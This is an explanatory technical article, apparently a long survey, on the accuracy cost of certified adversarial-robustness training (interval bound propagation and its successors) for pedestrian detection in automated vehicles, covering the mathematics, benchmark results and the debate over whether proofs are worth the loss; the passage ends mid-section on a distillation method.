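# The accuracy cost of certified training for safety-critical perception

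## What certified training promises and what it may cost a vehicle

Certified training is a family of methods for producing neural networks with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no change below a stated size can alter the network's output. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, often millions. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Automated vehicles use such networks to find people, cars and signs in camera images. Engineers do not write the rule for recognizing a pedestrian and cannot inspect it afterwards, which makes any proof about the network attractive.

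Networks produced by certified training usually make more mistakes on ordinary, unaltered images than networks trained in the standard way. This lowers their scores on benchmarks of small photographs, and in a car it could mean missing a pedestrian on a clear afternoon when nobody has tampered with anything. The effect on pedestrian detection is uncertain because nobody appears to have published the most relevant figure, the share of pedestrians that a detector still finds after training with interval bound propagation (IBP), the bounding technique behind the leading certified methods. Most of the evidence comes from networks that classify small images, and applying it to driving requires an argument.

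### From camera image to brake

A camera delivers each frame as a grid of numbers from 0 to 255, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An object detector turns the grid into a list of boxes, each with a class label ("pedestrian") and a confidence score. Engineers choose a detection threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame. A planner works out whether the paths of the car and the pedestrian will cross, and applies the brakes if they will.

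Missing a pedestrian in a single frame usually does no harm, because the tracker keeps a memory of recent frames, but a run of misses can lead to a crash. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car in the road ahead after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. At 30 frames a second, those 14 frames last just under half a second. Consecutive frames look much alike, so whatever causes a miss in one frame will often cause another in the next. *Perception Simplex* (2022) cites a survey of fatal collisions involving automated vehicles in which undetected obstacles appear repeatedly.

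A false alarm is dangerous in a different way, because the car brakes hard for a shadow or a poster and the driver behind may not stop in time.

Two figures measure these errors. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports (the miss rate is the remainder), and precision is the share of reported objects that are real. If a street has ten pedestrians and the detector draws twelve boxes, nine of them around actual people, recall is 90% and precision is 75%. Raising the threshold until only seven boxes remain, all of them correct, increases precision to 100% and reduces recall to 70%, even though the network has not changed. A claim that a training method lowers recall therefore means little unless the comparison holds precision, or the rate of false alarms, fixed.

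Someone also has to decide what counts as detecting a person. The usual criterion, which *Hermes' Seal* (2026) follows, requires the right class and enough overlap between the predicted box and the true one. *Hermes' Seal* also requires the detector to find every object flagged as safety-critical, such as a pedestrian or a red light, however good its average performance is. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) has a stricter rule for the box, and treats a pedestrian detection as safe only if the predicted box contains the entire labelled box.

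### Adversarial examples and the images around an image

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so slightly that a human notices nothing but a network gets it wrong. In the textbook case, a network misclassifies a photograph of a panda after faint noise is added. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, give an example closer to driving. Their mobile robot followed hand gestures captured by a camera, and changing each pixel value by at most 2 steps on the 0–255 scale turned a "stop" command into an "activate" command.

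Such images are easy to make. Training already calculates how the network's error changes with each adjustable number, and the same calculation works for pixels. An attacker computes which way to change each pixel to raise the error, then changes them all at once. Random noise of the same size raises the error through some pixels and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiable networks, accordingly describes small adversarial perturbations as easy to compute but rare by chance, and much of the argument about vehicles depends on that observation.

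To prove anything, one has to say exactly which changes the proof covers. The standard choice is a perturbation radius, written ε, which caps the change to every pixel value separately. For an image $x$ the perturbation set is

$$C_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}.$$

A pixel with the value 100 may become anything from 98 to 102 at a radius of 2/255, and anything from 92 to 108 at 8/255. Neither change is easy to see, but the set of possible images is enormous because every value can change independently. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and five whole-number choices for each give roughly $10^{2147}$ images at the smaller radius, too many for any test programme to check. Both ranges are still narrow, since a cloud crossing the sun can take the same pixel from 100 to 60.

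### Standard, adversarial and certified training

All three kinds of training adjust the network to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. Each kind reduces a different loss.

Standard training minimises the loss on the image as the camera took it. Adversarial training first runs an attack on the image, takes the worst version that the attack finds, and minimises the loss on that. Certified training minimises a computed ceiling on the loss, one that no image in the perturbation set can exceed. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the relation between the last two as a pair of inequalities around the true worst case:

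$$L(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in C_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \bar{L}(x, y).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct label, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the attacked image and $\bar{L}$ the ceiling. In an invented example, a photograph of a pedestrian might have an ordinary loss of 0.1, a loss of 0.7 under attack and a true worst-case loss of 0.9. Computing the worst case exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so a bounding method supplies a ceiling of, say, 2.5. Standard training tries to reduce the 0.1, adversarial training the 0.7 and certified training the 2.5. When the ceiling falls far enough, the correct class must outscore every other class across the whole set, and the image is certified. The gap between 0.9 and 2.5 comes from the looseness of the bound and corresponds to no image, but certified training has to reduce it along with the real weaknesses,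 which makes the network less flexible.

Adversarial training is not enough on its own because an attack can miss an error that exists. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, shows a handwritten "8" that withstood 200 steps of a standard attack from ten random starting points. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found a version that the network classified as a "2".

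De Palma reports that verification software generally cannot verify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Certified training produces networks that are easier to verify, but by De Palma's account they are less accurate on unaltered images than adversarially trained networks and less resistant to attacks when tested.

Engineers can reduce the accuracy cost of certified training, up to a point, by asking for less proof. Most current methods combine the upper bound on worst-case loss with either the ordinary loss or the loss on attacked inputs, in adjustable proportions. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that each method should therefore be shown as a whole curve of possible trade-offs, and that the usual practice of publishing one point per method has misled the field about which methods are better.

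### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Three measures recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Certified accuracy is the share that are both correctly classified and certified. The table below applies these measures to one network, tested on ten invented images at one radius.

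| Image | Unaltered | After the attack | Certificate | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | yes | clean, attacked, certified |
| 5 | right | right | no: the image is safe, but the bound is too loose to show it | clean, attacked |
| 6 | right | right | no: a harmful change exists, and the attack missed it | clean, attacked |
| 7–8 | right | wrong | no | clean |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | no | none |
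| 10 | wrong | wrong | yes, for the wrong answer | none |

Clean accuracy is 80%, attacked accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 40%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed attacked accuracy, because a certificate for a correct answer covers every image in the set, including whichever one the attack produces. Attacked accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attack can leave a misclassified image unchanged.

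This holds only for the same network, images and radius. One network's certified accuracy can easily beat another network's attacked accuracy.

The true worst-case accuracy in the table is 50% (images 1 to 5). Attacked accuracy is higher because it also includes image 6, and certified accuracy is lower because it leaves out image 5. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on a looser method, and counted the image as vulnerable if that failed too.

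Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate concerns the nearest image that gets a different answer, not whether the present answer is correct. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives the same output for every input and therefore always earns a certificate. In driving, the equivalent would be a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image. No change to an image could alter its answer, but the network would be useless for detecting pedestrians.

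All three accuracies describe classification, where each image has one label. A detector must also find each object, draw a box around it and score it above a threshold, so a ten-point drop in clean accuracy might lower recall by less than ten points, or by much more for small and distant people.

### The dispute

Two results from Gowal and colleagues illustrate most of the disagreement over certified training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, their standard network classified 83% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack at 8/255. Their IBP-trained network classified 49% of unaltered images correctly, with 32% certified. Which network looks better depends on whether the reader is more worried about attacks or everyday use. Methods have improved since, though De Palma still describes the loss in ordinary performance as significant.

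Those who want proof start from the safety case, the structured argument a manufacturer assembles to show that a vehicle is acceptably safe. *Certified Control* (2021) observes that a safety case must show that perception interprets sensor data correctly, yet vision systems rely on large, unverified networks. More testing does not obviously close this gap. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out that test cases are finite, while a disturbance that varies continuously has infinitely many settings. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) add that accuracy under attack is only as reliable a measure as the best attack known at the time of the test. Many defences have looked strong until somebody improved the attack, whereas a valid certificate still holds when attacks improve. They also argue that the loss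 of accuracy comes from current methods and is not inevitable, because a network that is accurate, robust and efficient to certify can exist in theory where differently labelled images are well enough separated.

The opposing argument is that the guarantee protects against the wrong danger. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) accepts that attacks on real systems are possible, but argues that they need considering only where there is an adversary. It also doubts that formal robustness guarantees would add anything clear to a certification process, even if they were practical. Pedestrians step into the road every day, and if the protected network misses more of them, the guarantee does nothing for the people it misses. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022)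 tested newer techniques on driving and robot tasks and concluded that the harm to ordinary accuracy still outweighed the improvements by an order of magnitude. Most of their experiments used adversarial training and only one used certified training, so the result supports the opposing argument but doesn't settle the matter.

Both positions have weaknesses. Ghalan and colleagues, who favour verification, concede that a pixel-by-pixel set large enough to include a night-time view also includes images no camera could form, and that a bound over such a set is uninformative about real conditions. On the other side, the argument that failures are "rare by chance" gives no assurance against a deliberate attacker, particularly if thousands of cars run the same network. Both sides also rely on a weak link between the network's performance and the vehicle's safety. *Assumption Generation for the Verification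 of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls it unknown how partial guarantees about a network relate to the safety of the whole vehicle, which also has a tracker, a planner and often other sensors. The extra misses are hard to judge for the same reason, since some will be single frames that the tracker covers and others will be the fourteen in a row that end in a collision.

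## How interval bound propagation trains a network, and why accuracy falls

Interval bound propagation computes an upper bound on the loss by replacing each value the network computes with a lower and an upper limit. Each pixel value in the camera image first becomes the range that the perturbation radius allows. Each layer then turns the intervals it receives into new ones, and the last layer gives a range for the score of each class. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no image in the perturbation set can change the answer. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is little enough to repeat for every training image.

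### Passing intervals through the layers

Networks in this literature mostly alternate between affine and ReLU layers. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums the results and adds a constant. A ReLU layer replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

For affine layers, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre $\mu$ and its half-width $r$. With weights $W$ and constants $b$, the new centre and half-width are

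$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with its minus signs removed. The signs disappear because an uncertain input makes the output uncertain whether its weight is positive or negative. Take two pixel values centred on 0.5 and 0.3, each with a half-width of 0.1, and give them weights of 2 and −3. The centre of the output is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 and its half-width is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the output lies between −0.4 and 0.6.

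A larger input to ReLU never gives a smaller output, so IBP applies ReLU to both limits of an interval. For example, the interval from −0.4 to 0.6 becomes 0 to 0.6.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. IBP then takes the worst case the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Bounding the scores separately can make certification fail even when the correct class always scores highest. Suppose a hidden value $h$ lies between 1 and 2, the correct class, pedestrian, scores $3h$, and background scores $2h$. The pedestrian score is always higher by $h$. But the separate intervals run from 3 to 6 for pedestrian and from 2 to 4 for background, so the certificate fails because 3 is less than 4. Gowal and colleagues avoid this at the last layer by subtracting the two formulas before computing the bounds. The difference,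 $3h - 2h = h$, is at least 1, so the certificate succeeds.

### The loss and the training schedule

The training loss mixes the ordinary scores $z$ with the pessimistic scores $\hat z(\epsilon)$:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon), y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $y$ the correct class and $\kappa$ the weight on clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues start with $\kappa = 1$ and lower it slowly to 1/2. They also raise the radius gradually from zero, where the two terms are identical, to the target. Their ablation tests showed that this slow increase in radius is necessary. The final training radius can exceed the one used for testing. For example, their best network for handwritten digits at a test radius of 0.1 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) was trained at 0.2.

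Choices of $\kappa$ vary. Kaulen and colleagues describe a schedule in which $\kappa$ falls to 0, leaving no clean term at the end, and note that later work considered this transition unnecessary.

The slow start makes sense because the intervals in an untrained network are very loose. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) calculated the expected looseness for networks with random weights and no ReLU layers. With two layers and 500 hidden units between them, the true output range is on average only 5.6% as wide as the interval. The looseness compounds with depth, and by their formula six such layers give intervals more than 5,000 times too wide. A loss computed from those intervals at full radius would contain almost no information about the image.

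By the end of training, the intervals fit far better. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with a near-exact solver on their finished CIFAR-10 networks. At 8/255, IBP alone failed to certify 68.4% of test images and the solver failed on 68.0%. At 2/255 the gap was wider, 55.9% against 50.0%. The bounding method stayed the same, so the fit improved because training changed the network into one that simple intervals describe well. That change causes much of the loss in clean accuracy.

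### Why intervals penalise cancellation

Each step of IBP is exact on its own. The bounds become loose when the steps are combined, because IBP tracks the range of each hidden value but not which values occur together.

Suppose two hidden units both equal $x$, where $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0. But IBP bounds each unit separately, so it includes the impossible case where one unit is 0.4 and the other is 0.6, and it computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference.

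Useful features can have the same structure as that contrived network. Let $p$ be the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, $q$ the brightness of the road behind it and $s$ the brightness of a patch nearby. One hidden unit computes $p+s$, another computes $q+s$, and the next layer subtracts them to get the contrast $p-q$. If each brightness can change by up to 0.1, the contrast can change by at most 0.2, but IBP gives a bound of 0.4 because it counts the uncertainty in $s$ twice.

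Suppose the coat is brighter than the road by 0.3, and the network multiplies this contrast by a weight $a$ to get its evidence for a pedestrian. In the true worst case the evidence is $0.3a - 0.2a = 0.1a$, which is still positive, so the feature is robust and training should strengthen it. The interval calculation gives $0.3a - 0.4a = -0.1a$, and the only way to improve that number is to shrink $a$ towards zero. Training on the bound alone would therefore remove a feature whose evidence stays positive under every permitted change to the image. With $\kappa$ at 1/2, the clean loss pushes $a$ up, and the weight settles at an intermediate value.

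In this toy case the network could drop $s$ and compare $p$ with $q$ directly, which makes the interval exact. Deep networks have thousands of units that depend on the same pixels, and removing these shared dependencies while keeping the useful comparisons is much harder.

### When the intervals are exact

Mao and colleagues worked out how much a network must give up for the intervals to be exact. They compared the IBP range with the narrowest range that contains every output the network can produce. For two affine layers with no ReLU between them, and the same radius $\epsilon$ on every input, the half-widths are

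$$\text{narrowest: } |W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{IBP: } |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon.$$

The narrowest range is calculated by multiplying the weights and then taking absolute values, so positive and negative effects can cancel. IBP takes the absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. The network's propagation tightness is the half-width of the narrowest range divided by the half-width of the IBP range. It is 1 when IBP is exact, 0.5 in the coat example and 0 for the two equal units.

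For this two-layer network, tightness reaches 1 only if, for each input and output, all the paths through the hidden units push the output in the same direction. Mao and colleagues prove that, when every weight is nonzero and there are $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, this condition lets only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ overall effects of inputs on outputs have a freely chosen sign. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 out of 100.

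For example, a network might have two inputs, "upright shape" and "wheels", and two outputs, "pedestrian" and "cyclist". An upright shape should raise both scores, while wheels should raise the cyclist score and lower the pedestrian score. If every hidden unit connects to both inputs and both outputs, no choice of weights can produce that pattern and also have exact intervals. Giving each input its own hidden unit solves the problem but uses up units, which fits the same paper's finding that IBP-trained networks benefit from width.

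Real networks have ReLU layers, so Mao and colleagues estimated tightness for very small changes around individual images. On a small digit network, their estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value at radii up to the training radius. The next table gives their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R is adversarial training with a mild extra penalty based on interval bounds, and SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around an attacked image. The IBP-R accuracies come from earlier publications.

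| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii, but certified accuracy follows no consistent pattern. At 2/255, the IBP network is by far the tightest of the three with certified results, yet it has the fewest certificates. A more thorough verifier can certify many inputs on a network whose interval bounds are loose, so the extra tightness doesn't help. At 8/255, the tighter networks have more certificates, though going from 0.950 to 0.977 lowers clean accuracy by six points and adds no certificates.

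A table like this can't show that tightness causes the loss, since the methods differ in other ways. Mao and colleagues have better evidence from varying only the box size within SABR. As they shrank the box, tightness fell and both clean and certified accuracy rose. Once tightness dropped below about 0.5, certified accuracy fell.

They also tested whether a bigger network would solve the problem. Adding depth helped up to seven layers and then hurt, while adding width helped throughout, with diminishing returns. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network at 2/255 raised the clean accuracy of IBP only from 67.9% to 68.1%. They say that width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but their own figures for IBP at 8/255 show a small drop, from 34.2% to 34.0%.

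### Why looser bounds train better

If loose intervals are what lowers accuracy, the natural fix is a tighter bounding method, or relaxation. Several exist, and they keep a formula that relates each hidden value to the original pixels instead of keeping only an interval. For the two equal units, such a method would subtract $x$ from $x$ and get 0. It still has to approximate any ReLU whose input might be positive or negative, by enclosing the bend between straight lines.

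*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) compared IBP with four tighter relaxations. As expected, the tighter relaxations certified more images on a fixed network with standard training, but they did worse than IBP when used for training. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, a network trained with IBP reached 86.8% certified accuracy, while the same network trained with CROWN, the tightest of the five, reached 70.2%. Across four datasets, one tighter relaxation narrowly beat IBP in a single test, but none beat it consistently.

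If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it can certify any network that the looser one can. The best network under the tighter relaxation must therefore be at least as good as the best under the looser one, as Jovanović and colleagues prove. So when training with the tighter relaxation produces a worse network, better networks exist but training has failed to find them.

They give two reasons, both to do with how training works. The first is that training adjusts each weight by following the local slope of the loss, and some tight relaxations make the loss jump. Take a network with one adjustable weight $w$ that outputs $\text{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. For any $w$ from −1 to 1, the true minimum output is 1. CROWN computes its lower bound from one of two straight lines, whichever fits better. The bound is 1, which is correct, while $w$ is at or below zero.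 Above zero, CROWN switches lines and the bound becomes $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ crosses zero, and the slope on either side doesn't reflect the drop. A realistic network has many such jumps.

The other reason is that tight bounds can depend on the weights in a very complicated way. As the first layer's weights move along a line, the IBP bounds change in straight segments. The CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials, and the paper's formula allows a degree of up to 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The real curves are surely simpler than that upper limit, but they have many dips where training can get stuck.

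The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately damaged IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount. Other versions widened the intervals by less, so they were strictly tighter, but introduced jumps. At one setting, the version without jumps reached 80.0% certified accuracy on digits. A tighter version with few jumps reached 81.8%, but a tighter version with very many jumps averaged only 57.0%. Tighter intervals help, as long as training can still follow the slope.

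If jumps in the loss are what make tighter relaxations train worse than IBP, smoothing the loss should let them do better. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by averaging the loss over many small random changes to the weights. On a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, smoothed training with DeepPoly (mathematically the same as CROWN) gave 54.2% clean and 39.0% certified accuracy, compared with 48.1% and 37.7% for ordinary IBP training. Both measures improved, so at least part of the drop in accuracy under IBP was avoidable on that network.

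At a radius of 8/255, smoothed DeepPoly training reached 22.2% certified accuracy, compared with 25.7% for ordinary IBP, and its clean accuracy was also lower. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger restraint that IBP imposes, and they acknowledge that jumps and sensitivity may not be the whole explanation. A cheaper version of their smoothing beat the best interval-based methods on five-layer networks at small radii, but it needed too much computation to run on the seven-layer network, which has produced the better scores.

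In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved that IBP training of a sufficiently wide two-layer network will, with high probability, reach zero error on its training images if the radius is small enough. Above a certain radius, the guarantee does not hold for a network of any width. The proof doesn't show that training fails at those larger radii, and it covers a far simpler network than those used in cars.

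### What interval-certifiable networks can represent

Better training can produce an accurate network with good interval bounds only if such a network exists. Overlapping groups of researchers have proved two theorems on this question that seem to contradict each other.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) shows that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any margin of error, some ReLU network matches the function and has interval bounds that are correct to within that margin. However, in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove that intervals cannot completely certify any ReLU network, whatever its shape, on a simple dataset of three points on a line.

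The theorems are compatible because "completely" requires a proof over every interval around each point, right up to where the regions of differently labelled points touch. If there is a gap between the regions, the encouraging theorem applies. We can choose a function that equals 1 around every pedestrian image and −1 around every other image, and slopes between these values in the gap. If a network's interval bounds are accurate to within 0.5 for this function, they always have the correct sign around each image, so every image is certified.

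Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the gap between certified accuracy of about 60% and standard accuracy above 95% on CIFAR-10. That seems too strong, because a benchmark only requires a proof at one fixed radius around each image, and the regions need not touch. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is more relevant because it allows gaps between the regions. It concerns points two units apart with alternating labels, where the classification must be proven within 0.5 of each point. For nine or more points, intervals can't prove this for any network with one hidden layer, no matter how many units it has, even though such networks can classify the points robustly.

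The encouraging theorem guarantees that a network exists, but not that it is small or that training could find it.

Tighter relaxations have similar limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions a ReLU network can represent with exact bounds. With a single input, tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more functions than IBP does. With two or more inputs, even the tightest method that treats each ReLU separately can't exactly bound the larger of two numbers. A ReLU network can compute this as $\max(x,y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x-y)$. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so does the answer, but IBP gives an upper limit of 2 and the tighter method gives 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no rearrangement of the network removes the error for every input range. The proof doesn't cover methods that bound several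 ReLUs together, but these need a lot of computation.

These results concern exact bounds, but a certificate only needs bounds tight enough to prove the property being certified. The results mean that an accurate network that is easy to certify is harder to find, but they leave open whether one of practical size exists.

### Whether the data force a trade-off

Some of the accuracy loss might be unrelated to the bounds, because any classifier that ignores small input changes may have to be less accurate, even with a perfect verifier. Most of the debate about this comes from research on adversarial training, and Kaulen and colleagues describe the trade-off as mostly unexplored for certified training.

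Tsipras and colleagues made the best-known case for an inherent trade-off in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), using an artificial dataset. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each example has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 in the direction of the label. One weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it 99.9% of the time.

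If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, the attacker can shift all the faint features against the label, so that predictions based on their average are wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature barely changes. A classifier that has to withstand the attack must therefore ignore the faint features and rely on the strong one, which gives 90% accuracy. It loses ten points of clean accuracy that no improvement in training or verification could recover.

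Zhang and Sun reach a similar conclusion for real images in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024). The Bayes error is the share of mistakes that even an ideal classifier makes, because some inputs could belong to more than one class. Requiring one answer across a neighbourhood adds to those mistakes wherever the neighbourhoods of two classes overlap. They estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 can't exceed about 67%. Any such figure depends on how much the classes overlap, which is hard to estimate from a limited sample of images with thousands of pixel values each.

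Yang and colleagues disagree in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020). They measured distances between images with different labels in four standard datasets and found them well above the usual attack radii. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels differed by about 0.21 in the pixel value where they differed most, on a scale of 0 to 1. The usual attack radius of 8/255 is about 0.03. If the classes themselves are this well separated, an accurate and robust classifier must exist and the loss of accuracy comes from training methods, as Mangal and colleagues also argue.

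The measurement is less decisive than it looks, because we can infer little about unsampled images from the distances between sampled ones. In the invented dataset above, two random examples will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of their 10,000 features. A researcher who measured those distances would report excellent separation, even though a change of 0.06 defeats the best classifier.

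A better reason to doubt an inherent trade-off at these radii is that human vision is an accurate and robust classifier for clear images. A person who recognises a pedestrian in a clear photograph will still do so after every pixel has changed by 8/255. The argument is weaker for poor images. If a person in dark clothing at night differs from the background by only a few brightness steps, a permitted change could erase the person, and the trade-off for that image is real.

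### How much better methods could recover

On four-layer CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, IBP-R had 15 points more clean accuracy than pure IBP and 11 points more certified accuracy. Both networks had the same architecture and training data, so the training method accounts for the 15 points that pure IBP lost. At 8/255, SABR recovered six points of clean accuracy with no change in certified accuracy.

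The remaining gap is harder to explain. At 2/255, the IBP-R network was only three points below the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, SABR was 21 points below, and any of the three causes could account for some of that. Comparison with adversarial training can't settle the question, because without certificates nobody knows how robust the more accurate networks truly are. De Palma does show that training certified networks to imitate the internal features of adversarially trained ones can close some of the gap.

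Wider networks, or verifiers that bound several units together, may also overcome limits on what a network can represent, if the computation they need comes down. But no training method will help where classes overlap, meaning that a permitted change really can make a pedestrian look like empty road. The engineer then has to accept a smaller radius or give the network more information, such as from a sharper camera or a second sensor.

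## How much clean accuracy is lost on image benchmarks

At a perturbation radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one of the best current certified methods classifies 81.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.2% for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. At 8/255 the figures are 55.2% and 78.2%, so the loss grows from about 7 points to about 23. Both losses would probably be larger compared with a network trained only for ordinary accuracy. These results are for classifying photographs, so they don't directly measure how many pedestrians a detector would miss.

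### Mixing an attack with a bound

The most accurate certified methods train on a mix of the loss under attack and a computed upper bound on the loss. Each method uses an adjustable parameter α to set the mix, from 0 (only the loss under attack) to 1 (only the bound).

SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an attacked image, uses α to set the size of the box. If $\bar L_r(x,y)$ is the IBP ceiling on the loss over all images within radius $r$ of $x$, the SABR loss is

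$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \bar L_{\alpha\epsilon}(x_\alpha, y),$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the attacked image, moved back towards the original just far enough for the box to fit inside the full perturbation set. At 8/255 with α = 0.7, the box has a radius of 5.6/255 and its centre lies at most 2.4/255 from the original image. A smaller box gives tighter intervals, but the loss then ignores the rest of the perturbation set.

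MTL-IBP keeps the full region and takes a weighted average of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) + \alpha\,\bar L_\epsilon(x, y).$$

CC-IBP averages the scores before it computes the loss. For each wrong class, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. With $m_{\text{adv}}$ for the margins on the attacked image, $\underline m$ for the lowest margins that IBP allows, and $\ell$ for the classification loss as a function of the margins,

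$$L_{\text{CC}} = \ell\big((1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\underline m\big).$$

The invented pedestrian photograph from the first section had a loss of 0.7 under attack and a ceiling of 2.5. With α at 0.5, MTL-IBP gives their average, 1.6. With only two classes, losses of 0.7 and 2.5 correspond to margins of about −0.01 and −2.41. CC-IBP averages these margins to −1.21, which gives a loss of 1.47. The difference hardly matters in practice. In De Palma's runs at 2/255, CC-IBP averaged 79.8% clean and 63.5% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP averaged 79.9% and 63.2%.

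The best value of α depends heavily on the radius. De Palma's CC-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 use 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even 0.01 has an effect, because the interval bounds of an adversarially trained network are so loose that one hundredth of the gap is still large. At 8/255 the bound has half the weight, so training is much closer to pure IBP and incurs more of its loss in clean accuracy.

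With α below 1, none of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that a network is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier checks this after training. When its first bound is too loose, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases, which are easier to bound. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found an adversarial image or run out of time. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image. He estimated that verifying networks trained using CC-IBP with an added teacher took an average of about 11 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at 2/255 and about 1 second at 8/255.

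### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture and has already been adversarially trained, so the student may gain some of the teacher's accuracy while the interval bound keeps the student verifiable.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, copies the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's $i$-th feature on the unaltered image. For the student, CC-Dist mixes the feature on the attacked image with its IBP limits, using the same α as CC-IBP, to get a lower value $l_i$ and an upper value $u_i$. The loss is

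$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}} = L_{\text{CC}} + \frac{5}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\max\{(l_i-t_i)^2,\,(u_i-t_i)^2\},$$

where $w$ is the number of features. The extra term is five times the average squared distance from the teacher's feature to whichever limit is further away. De Palma kept the factor of five fixed in the main experiments, so α still sets the trade-off.

When De Palma replaced the robust teacher with a network that had only standard training, the student's clean accuracy at 2/255 hardly changed (81.48% against 81.55%), but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%.

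Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, copy the teacher's final class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, has the loss

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\bar L_\epsilon(x,y).$$

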